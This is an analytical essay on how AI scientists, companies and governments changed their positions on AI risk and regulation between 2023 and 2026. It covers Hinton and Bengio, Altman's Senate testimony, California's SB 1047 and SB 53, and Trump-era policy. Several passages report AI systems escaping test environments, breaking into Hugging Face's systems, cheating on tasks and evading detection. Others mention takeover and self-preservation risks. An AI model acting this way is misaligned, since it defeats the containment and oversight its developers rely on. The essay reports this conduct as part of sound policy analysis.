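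The FAQ also breaks the risk into steps. Let P_A be the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, P_B is the probability that someone will order such an AI to do something catastrophic, and P_C the probability that someone's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. P_D is the probability that existing defences will hold. The risk, if governments change nothing, is then roughly

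P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

With invented values of 0.5 for the first three and 0.8 for the last, this comes to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. A sceptic who lowers the first value, P_A, to 0.05 and accepts the rest gets 0.75%. A single disagreement about timing can therefore account for much of the dispute among experts.

In 2024 Bengio focused on what might happen after that first step. Obsolete's introduction to an interview with him summarises his concern that human-level systems could improve themselves until they became a new and more intelligent species. People have driven hundreds of species extinct, mostly by accident, and he feared that humanity could be next. In a blog post that July he rejected the complaint that this was Pascal's wager, in which a huge stake outweighs a minute probability, because he did not think the probability was minute.

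Bengio believed he could have seen the problem sooner. In the 2023 post, he said he had been "somehow looking the other way". He wrote that people want to think their work does good, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments. He mentioned a grandchild, then 20 months old, and said he wished on some days that he could brush the thoughts away. He also warned that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

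### From a risk to a policy

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brown reported that more than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. Bengio signed, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. Bengio explained that bad actors could cheaply adapt a harmless-looking language model for malicious uses, and that AutoGPT, a program that gives a language model goals to pursue on the internet, had shown how easily a chatbot could become an agent.

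In May, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the US Senate for licensing two weeks earlier, also signed. The statement named no policy, which helps explain how university scientists and the heads of the companies they were worried about could both sign it.

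Hinton made few policy proposals. He suggested "some sort of global regulation", and said that scientists should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. But he told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause, because China would not join one. In the talk that Brown reported, he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, and that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to push. His one source of hope was that all countries had a reason to cooperate, because an AI takeover would be bad for every one of them.

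Bengio went much further. In the FAQ, he recommends monitoring, capability tests, licensing, reporting duties and audits, all of which a government can introduce without knowing what future systems will look like. He would also restrict access to superhuman systems that are not demonstrably safe, and put international organisations that serve no single company or country in control of the most powerful systems.

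These proposals rest on assumptions that go beyond the risk argument. Bengio claimed, for example, that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. That is true if misuse is rare to begin with. But if a million people have access and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe is nearly certain. With a thousand people, the chance falls to about 1%, a hundredfold reduction. The risk also depends on who the thousand are. Bengio wanted highly ethical people who follow strict procedures and are overseen by strong democratic institutions. Someone who shares his fear of AI but distrusts governments could reasonably prefer wide access.

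### Why LeCun and Ng did not move

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and later the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In April 2023 he and LeCun held an online discussion to oppose the pause. Both were leading experts on neural networks, so ignorance of the technology does not explain their position.

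LeCun thought that language models were a poor route to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and lack the grasp of the physical world, the lasting memory and the ability to plan that even a cat has. He also did not think that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argued that humans evolved that wish because they are a social species, and that engineers need not build it into machines. Engineers could give an AI system objectives that include guardrails, and improve these as the technology develops. He compared this to jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before inventing them.

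Ng said that he could not see a plausible path from AI to extinction, and that AI would help people deal with real dangers such as pandemics. Separately, he argued against the pause on the grounds that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand. He preferred rules on particular uses of AI to rules on the technology itself. Ng and Hinton disagreed about the danger but largely agreed about whether a pause was feasible.

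Bengio addressed several of these points in his FAQ. He agreed that current systems lacked something fundamental, but noted that billions of dollars were being spent on finding it and asked what would happen if the search succeeded within a few years. In response to the objection that nobody could have written aviation safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, he said that he "used to think exactly like this", but that a technology with more than 100 million users was well past that stage. Hinton's argument about subgoals, in which AI systems seek control as a means to other ends, is the natural reply to LeCun's point about dominance.

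The researchers also disagreed about what to do while the risk was uncertain. Bengio recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sided with Szilard. LeCun and Ng thought early restrictions would also do serious harm, for example by slowing progress and giving more power to the few companies able to comply.

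Events since then have weakened part of LeCun's case. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an intrusion takes planning. According to Bengio, AI agents had also left their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. They were breaking rules to finish what people had asked of them, which is closer to Hinton's account of subgoals than to a desire for power. These incidents do not bear on LeCun's point about the physical world.

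Commercial interest could have influenced both LeCun and Ng, who did not change their positions. LeCun's employer, Meta, stood to lose from strict rules on frontier models, and Ng invested in AI start-ups. But LeCun's low opinion of language models was awkward for Meta, which was spending heavily on them, and he still held that opinion after leaving at the end of 2025 to start a company based on a different approach. In *Safety vs Innovation?*, Daou (2026) introduced a February 2026 exchange between LeCun and Bengio by remarking on how far apart they were.

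Other critics thought Bengio was now worried about the wrong thing. Futurism quotes a writer named Reisner, who heard him warn of AI that might deceive its creators. Reisner noticed that Bengio did not mention how fake videos were already affecting public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint about researchers in general. In the FAQ, Bengio had argued for a single set of rules, based on human rights, to cover both present and future harms.

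### The two men's positions up to late 2026

Hinton's view of the risk has hardly changed. In the Romanes Lecture of February 2024 he said that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it. His policy views became more definite. In 2023 he saw no chance of a pause and did not call for one, but he later joined Bengio in calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, because one can ask for a policy while doubting that anyone will adopt it. On 13 October 2026 both men signed a letter from more than 400 scientists. According to BetaKit, the letter proposed an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems during tests, record every failure and eventually make the failures public.

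Bengio has moved in both directions. In October 2025 he was still warning that the race between companies could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. By January 2026 he was more optimistic, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the research at LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in Montreal the year before. LawZero wants to build a model that has no goals and only makes honest predictions about the world. Developers could then use it to check the behaviour of AI agents. Critics doubt that the method would be as reliable in practice, and think it may come too late to matter.

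Bengio became more hopeful about a technical solution but did not soften his demands on governments. In February 2026 he told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", citing early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licensing, compulsory liability insurance and a requirement that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Licensing had been in his FAQ three years earlier. He also named the concentration of power as a global threat in its own right, alongside misuse and loss of control, so he was still unwilling to simply trust whoever holds the technology.

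He did lose confidence that governments would act in time. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, he asked safety-minded employees to resign. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company must win because its rivals, or China, would be worse. He conceded that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, which is the main argument for staying. If the most careful people leave, less careful ones may take over their work.

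Bengio had something to gain from the appeal, which is a reason to discount the letter a little. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". His interest in LawZero has no bearing on what he said in 2023, two years before it existed.

### Prestige and regret as explanations

Headlines simplified Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind into a story about guilt. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, wrote that Hinton regretted his life's work, but Hinton told Lazarus that same week, "I don't really have regrets", and called the work a wise decision at the time. The BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost", and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter repeated this in *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*. Bengio says he never said this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging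 for someone who had built a career on doing good, and he said much the same to Time.

Regret, even where it was real, is unlikely to have caused the change, because a scientist regrets having built something dangerous only after coming to believe that it is dangerous. Guilt might be part of why the new views lasted. Bengio says his feelings worked against the change for years. In the 2026 letter he calls this "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His post of August 2023 already contains the substance of this account, which matters because people tend to embellish conversion stories as they retell them.

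A desire for prestige is harder to rule out as a motive. Dire warnings brought Hinton and Bengio a much larger audience, and they make deep learning, the field the two helped create, look more important. Hinton also gave up less by resigning than it seemed. He was 75, had sold his company to Google for $44 million, and told Lazarus that he was finding technical work harder. He also left because praise for Google would be more credible from outside the company. But both men had been famous for years before 2023, and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and had as large an audience, did not change his view. The capabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their views just after those systems appeared, which a wish for attention does not.

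However, the two changes are not independent evidence, because Bengio cites Hinton's Cambridge lecture as a reason to expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI. But Bengio had signed the pause letter two months before the lecture, so the lecture can only have strengthened a view he already held.

A researcher who responds honestly to evidence can still make a bad forecast. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He has since admitted that he underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He also expected too little of AI in language, so his record gives no clear reason to raise or lower his current estimate.

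## From requests for licensing to opposition: companies and California, 2023–2025

In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction risk, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require companies like OpenAI to apply for licences. In May 2025 he told the Senate that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be "disastrous". Microsoft's position changed in the same direction. Between those dates, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill with weaker requirements than licensing, while its rival Anthropic came to favour it. The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill, then signed a milder one a year later.

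### Altman before the Senate

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules that Congress should pass. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license any developer whose work passed a certain level of capability and that could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including one of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which mentions "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much weaker, since a developer would only have to tell the government what it was doing.

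Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to arrive, and not for existing models. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the rule should spare small companies, researchers and open-source developers. The agency could require licences above a certain amount of computing power, but he preferred a threshold based on particular abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. These limits count against the suspicion that he simply wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork, though licensing could still have protected OpenAI from any rival that grew large enough to need a licence.

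The 2025 hearing took place before the Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted as little regulation as possible. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous", then talked about training data, chip factories and standards that governments set too early. Lima-Strong's summary overstates Altman's position by saying he rejected the idea that developers should vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

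Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had grown more afraid of rules that go too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, and he wanted one light federal framework instead of fifty state ones.

Both testimonies concern prior approval, since a licence to release a model is a form of it. They do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can support licences for a few systems near AGI and still think it disastrous to require prior approval for every new model. But Altman did not draw that distinction in 2025, and his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) does not mention licensing.

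His forecast makes the charitable reading harder to sustain. In 2023 he wanted licences as AGI approached, but did not know when that would be. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. If he had still held his 2023 view, he would have been urging Congress to hurry. Instead he dropped the recommendation just as he came to expect AGI within a few years, which suggests that his underlying position had changed too.

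Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman in 2023, called the change an about-face. He suspects in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that Altman tells people what they want to hear. The two audiences wanted different things. In 2023 senators from both parties, including Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, backed a new federal AI agency, as the law firm Pillsbury noted at the time. Fortune (2025) described the second appearance as "worlds away" from the first. Altman pleased his hosts on both occasions, so he risked little with either statement, and neither is good evidence of what he believed.

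There is some evidence that Altman was not simply telling Cruz what he wanted to hear. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that he had made similar remarks in favor of letting industry work out the standards at its conference that year. Marcus also overstates the case in writing that Altman tried to block regulation "at every turn", since his answers to Schatz and Klobuchar are exceptions.

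### Microsoft's blueprint and Smith's warning

Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI*, nine days after the 2023 hearing. The company wanted the government to license highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Developers would have to know who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted a new agency to learn about a powerful model's testing "before such a model is deployed", according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*.

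The company repeated the request to Europeans that June, when it presented the blueprint in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023). In September, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* supported a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body. Backing a specific framework is a stronger commitment than praising regulation in general, because critics can later compare the company's conduct with the text.

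Smith also testified at the 2025 hearing, where he agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. He did not explain why his position had changed since 2023. His reversal is clearer than Altman's because in both years he was discussing what should happen between testing a model and releasing it.

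Smith kept more of his old position on other points. Asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards for AI, Smith said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith also argued that a country without rules of its own cannot influence anyone else's. He gave the example of privacy, where many American companies follow European law at home because the United States never passed a national privacy law.

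Microsoft and OpenAI should not count as two independent cases. CyberScoop noted in 2023 that their requests matched and that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft also had a growing interest in fast construction. Smith told the 2025 hearing that the company had 872 permit applications open in more than 40 countries and that one federal wetlands permit was taking 18 to 24 months. Those permits are unrelated to AI safety, but a company facing such delays is unlikely to want an AI licensing requirement as well.

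### What OpenAI asked of Brussels and the White House

Marcus complains that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act even as Altman asked Congress for regulation. The main evidence is a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, eight months before Altman's testimony. Time magazine made it public in June 2023. OpenAI argued in the paper that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 did not class such models as high-risk by default and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

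A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The paper is consistent with what he told Hirono, since he never asked for licences on the models OpenAI was then selling. Someone who mainly fears AGI would ask for strict rules on future systems and light ones on current products, but those rules also suit a company with products to sell. Nobody could tell the two motives apart until a legislature proposed strict rules for the next generation of models.

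In March 2025 OpenAI responded to a White House request for comments on a national AI plan by asking the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. In return, companies would voluntarily share their models with federal experts. OpenAI also wanted to keep the freedom to train on copyrighted material, and it warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shown how narrow the American lead was. The proposal did not include licensing or compulsory audits. This closely matched what Altman told Cruz's committee two months later, so by 2025 OpenAI's detailed requests agreed with its public position.

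### SB 1047

The first strict proposal for the next generation of models came from California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. But they would have judged the risk themselves and needed nobody's permission, so the bill was weaker than licensing, though stricter than a transparency law.

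Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins before Newsom vetoed it, though Cruz told the 2025 hearing that it was "overwhelmingly defeated". He said the bill would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration", referring to the state office that registers cars.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, at first withheld its support. In July 2024 it told legislators it would back the bill if they amended it. It objected mainly that the state could punish a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred, when nobody knew which precautions worked. Anthropic preferred to let each company write its own safety plan and be liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

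Legislators accepted much of this in mid-August. They removed the agency and allowed the attorney general to seek penalties only in cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", an established legal standard, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. False statements about safety would no longer count as perjury. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this.

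Anthropic changed its assessment of the bill after legislators amended it. The company had stated its conditions in advance, specifically enough for anyone to check whether the legislature had met them. Self-interest could also explain its letters, because most of the amendments reduced Anthropic's own legal exposure. However, a company that only wanted to avoid the law could have opposed it outright, as Google and Meta did.

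OpenAI also opposed the bill. On the same day as Amodei's letter, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the security risks of frontier models. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, since it covered anyone doing business in the state, and that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

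Kwon's argument for federal rather than state action was reasonable, because developers sell the same model in every state. But seven months later, OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement to the federal government. If OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 only because it was a state bill, it would probably have asked the federal government for something at least as strong.

### Newsom's veto and his signature

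Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model for risky purposes. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote in his veto message that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", which Casper and colleagues quote as an example of demanding evidence before action. But in the same message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

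Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had co-written the article on evidence-based policy with sixteen other researchers. Casper and colleagues criticise that article because five of its authors, including Li, did not disclose their ties to AI companies. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured disclosure by developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on similar ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

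| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Limits on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
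| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Most of the change was in the bill. SB 53 dropped every provision of SB 1047 that would have let the state object to a release. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

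However, Newsom's objection about smaller models applies to both bills, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its main duties for large companies. He may have changed his mind about that objection, but more likely it had mattered less to him than what SB 1047 would make companies do. Shortly before the veto he had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on California's industry, and SB 53 requires little that the leading companies were not already doing.

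Newsom had commissioned the report and the bill largely followed it, which is enough to explain why he signed. Politics may also have helped, since by 2025 a new administration in Washington was hostile to state AI laws, and Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, had something to gain from defying it.

The new bill also suited both sides of the argument about evidence. Published safety plans and incident reports supply the kind of evidence that Casper and colleagues wanted rules to generate, without committing the state to a view of how large the risks are.

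Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. The bill would require little change at Anthropic, which had published its own safety policy since 2023, and would require its competitors to publish one too. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

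### Research on industry influence

Critics have accused companies on both sides of seeking regulatory capture. When Microsoft asked for licences in 2023, Fortune noted the fear that large companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering".

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned industry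 influence on academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information.

These are the opinions of a small group, so they show which methods well-informed people suspect but not how often companies succeed. In 2023 critics saw capture in OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests for licensing, while the experts feared it would produce weak rules or none. Because capture fits both the requests and the later opposition, it cannot explain why a company went from one to the other. To explain that, the theory would have to specify when licensing helps a leading company, perhaps when its lead is long, and when it hurts.

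Tran and colleagues used official records to test one of the suspected methods more directly, asking whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They collected 2,664 public comments, like OpenAI's submission of March 2025, on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

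The study counts citations and cannot detect influence through private meetings. A comment may also have little effect even when officials mention it. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. The clearest case of influence in this period was in a state legislature, which neither study covers. Anthropic wrote a public letter asking California for specific amendments and got several of them within a month. Whether this was capture depends on whether the amendments made the bill worse for the public, which the two sides disputed.

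### China, investment and the order of events

The companies' defence is that circumstances had changed. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model close to OpenAI's best at step-by-step reasoning, and let anyone download it. Altman told Cruz's committee that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time", and Senator Cynthia Lummis put the lead over China at about six months. A given delay matters more when the lead is short, because a three-month review would use up an eighth of a two-year lead but half of a six-month one. Someone who cared equally about safety in both years could therefore have supported licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025.

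This is a serious argument, but concern about competition with China was not new. Graham raised it at the 2023 hearing, and Altman answered that some controls would need to have global effect. Earlier that day, Altman had suggested that American power over the chip supply could help bring other countries in. In 2025 he would have needed to explain why that plan no longer made sense. A review also does not always add delay. Altman had told the hearing that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release, and officials could do much of their work during such a period.

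Altman also told the 2025 hearing that Europeans got new products late because of a "long process before a model can go out". The AI Act cannot have been the reason, since its duties for general-purpose models took effect only that August and do not include government approval. Other European laws, such as those on data protection, are a more likely cause. The delays may have been real, but they are weak evidence of how burdensome a licence for a few frontier models would be.

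The order of events also counts against the defence. OpenAI sent its letter opposing SB 1047 in August 2024, more than two months before Trump's election and five months before R1, so neither can explain the letter. They may explain why Altman then stopped asking for a federal licence. Money may also explain it, because in January 2025 he had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. A company that needs the government's help with electricity and construction has reason not to annoy it, and people investing on that scale would not welcome a regulator that could block a release.

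Evidence about AI capabilities is the least likely cause of the change. Models improved a great deal between the two hearings and Altman expected AGI sooner, which by his reasoning in 2023 should have made him more supportive of licensing. The best counterargument is that experience had been reassuring. By May 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week without a catastrophe, and Altman told senators he was proud of OpenAI's safety record. But that experience came from the kind of model he had never wanted to license.

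Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it competed in the same market, depended on investors, and saw the same progress in China, yet supported a binding law, SB 53, in 2025. Those pressures therefore did not force a frontier developer to oppose every new rule. Anthropic's support does not show that it would have accepted a licence, since SB 53 is much weaker than what Altman and Smith asked for in 2023.

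IBM had opposed a new agency from the start. Christina Montgomery, its privacy chief, told the 2023 hearing that the government should regulate particular uses of AI through existing bodies, and that this was "not a new position" for the company. Graham was openly incredulous, but she kept to her view in front of senators who wanted to hear the opposite. Her testimony is therefore better evidence of what her company thought than anything Altman said at either hearing. The view also suited IBM, which sold AI to businesses and was not trying to build the largest models. OpenAI's position was still changing in 2025, and the company called for binding rules again in 2026.

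## Parties and governments turn from safety to growth, 2024–2025

In 2023, concern about AI crossed party lines in Washington. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, in Time's summary, dealt with threats to civil rights, privacy and national security. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but not to get permission before releasing them. By the end of 2025 his successor, Donald Trump, had revoked the order and was preparing to sue states that regulated AI. Britain and the European Union also turned towards growth in 2024 and 2025, under politicians who had little in common with Trump.

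### From a rally to a national plan

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order on 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed it, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. He claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech, and he promised to ban such censorship on his first day in office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The following July, the Republican Party (2024) put the pledge to cancel the order in its platform and added a new reason, that the order "hinders AI Innovation". The platform also objected that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

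| Date | Step | Main reason given | Recent events in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order | Censorship | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back |
| 8 July 2024 | Republican platform repeats the promise | Innovation and left-wing bias | OpenAI releases GPT-4o; Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Burdens on companies | DeepSeek releases R1 the same day |
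| 11 February 2025 | JD Vance speaks in Paris | Regulation could kill a young industry | R1 causes a sharp fall in American technology shares |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | American leadership | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state laws | Fifty different sets of rules | Anthropic reports that hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign |

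The election explains these dates much better than the events in the last column do. Trump had promised the revocation 13 months earlier, so R1 cannot have caused it, although the Washington Times (2025) reported the revocation alongside news of a Chinese firm's gains in AI. The date of the Action Plan also had nothing to do with mathematics. On 23 January Trump had signed a second order that asked for a plan within 180 days (Holland & Knight, 2025), and his staff delivered it on day 181.

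New evidence might still have affected the content of these policies. R1 strengthened the argument about China, and Vance spoke three weeks after its release. But models were improving throughout the period, and the same improvement can make one person worry about misuse and another about losing a race. Anthropic's report on the spying campaign was evidence of danger, yet Trump's next step was to attack state regulation. The administration did respond to such evidence in June 2026, when it set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The review followed what *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as rogue behaviour and a leap in hacking ability.

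The United States changed its position in 2025 because voters had elected a different president, not because Trump had changed his mind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presents the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI as a kept promise and a continuation of Trump's first term, when he signed an order promoting American leadership in AI (2019).

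Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames Biden for the division. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argues that Biden's 110-page order, issued without Congress, politicised the issue and derailed growing cross-party support for legislation. Trump's quick pledge to repeal the order fits this account, because a president's order is an obvious target for his opponent. But cross-party work continued after the order. A House task force with equal numbers from both parties delivered its report in December 2024, more than a year later, and the House Science Committee (2026) was still citing the report under Republican leadership.

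Vice-President Vance set out the new policy to foreign governments at the Paris AI summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the title of the first such summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He also warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The United States then did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

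Vance argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He too was applying an old view. As a senator in July 2024, he had told a hearing that he distrusted large AI companies that asked Congress for rules. However, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his remark that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

The Action Plan says more about safety than the speech suggested. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk. But it also says that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". It proposes a military research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on keeping AI systems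 under control, as well as improving federal scientists' ability to test models. The administration had rejected duties on companies, and what it regarded as left-wing politics, but kept much of the technical work on safety.

### Why two investors changed party

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024. Andreessen had supported Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, though he backed Mitt Romney in 2012. The endorsement was a change of party for him, but he had already held his view of AI regulation for at least a year.

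In June 2023 Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (quoted in Shin, 2023). He divided the supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who expect to make money from the rules. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thought the Bootleggers usually win. That December, in *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support political candidates for the first time. He called the firm "non-partisan, one issue voters". Tech Policy Press quoted this sceptically because it thought the movement's real aims were low taxes and light regulation for venture capital.

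On 5 July 2024, eleven days before the endorsement, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) repeated in *The Little Tech Agenda* that they would back or oppose politicians "regardless of party". They complained that federal agencies were harassing cryptocurrency companies and starting to do the same to AI, and that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups. They also said that a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold) would "absolutely kill" their industry.

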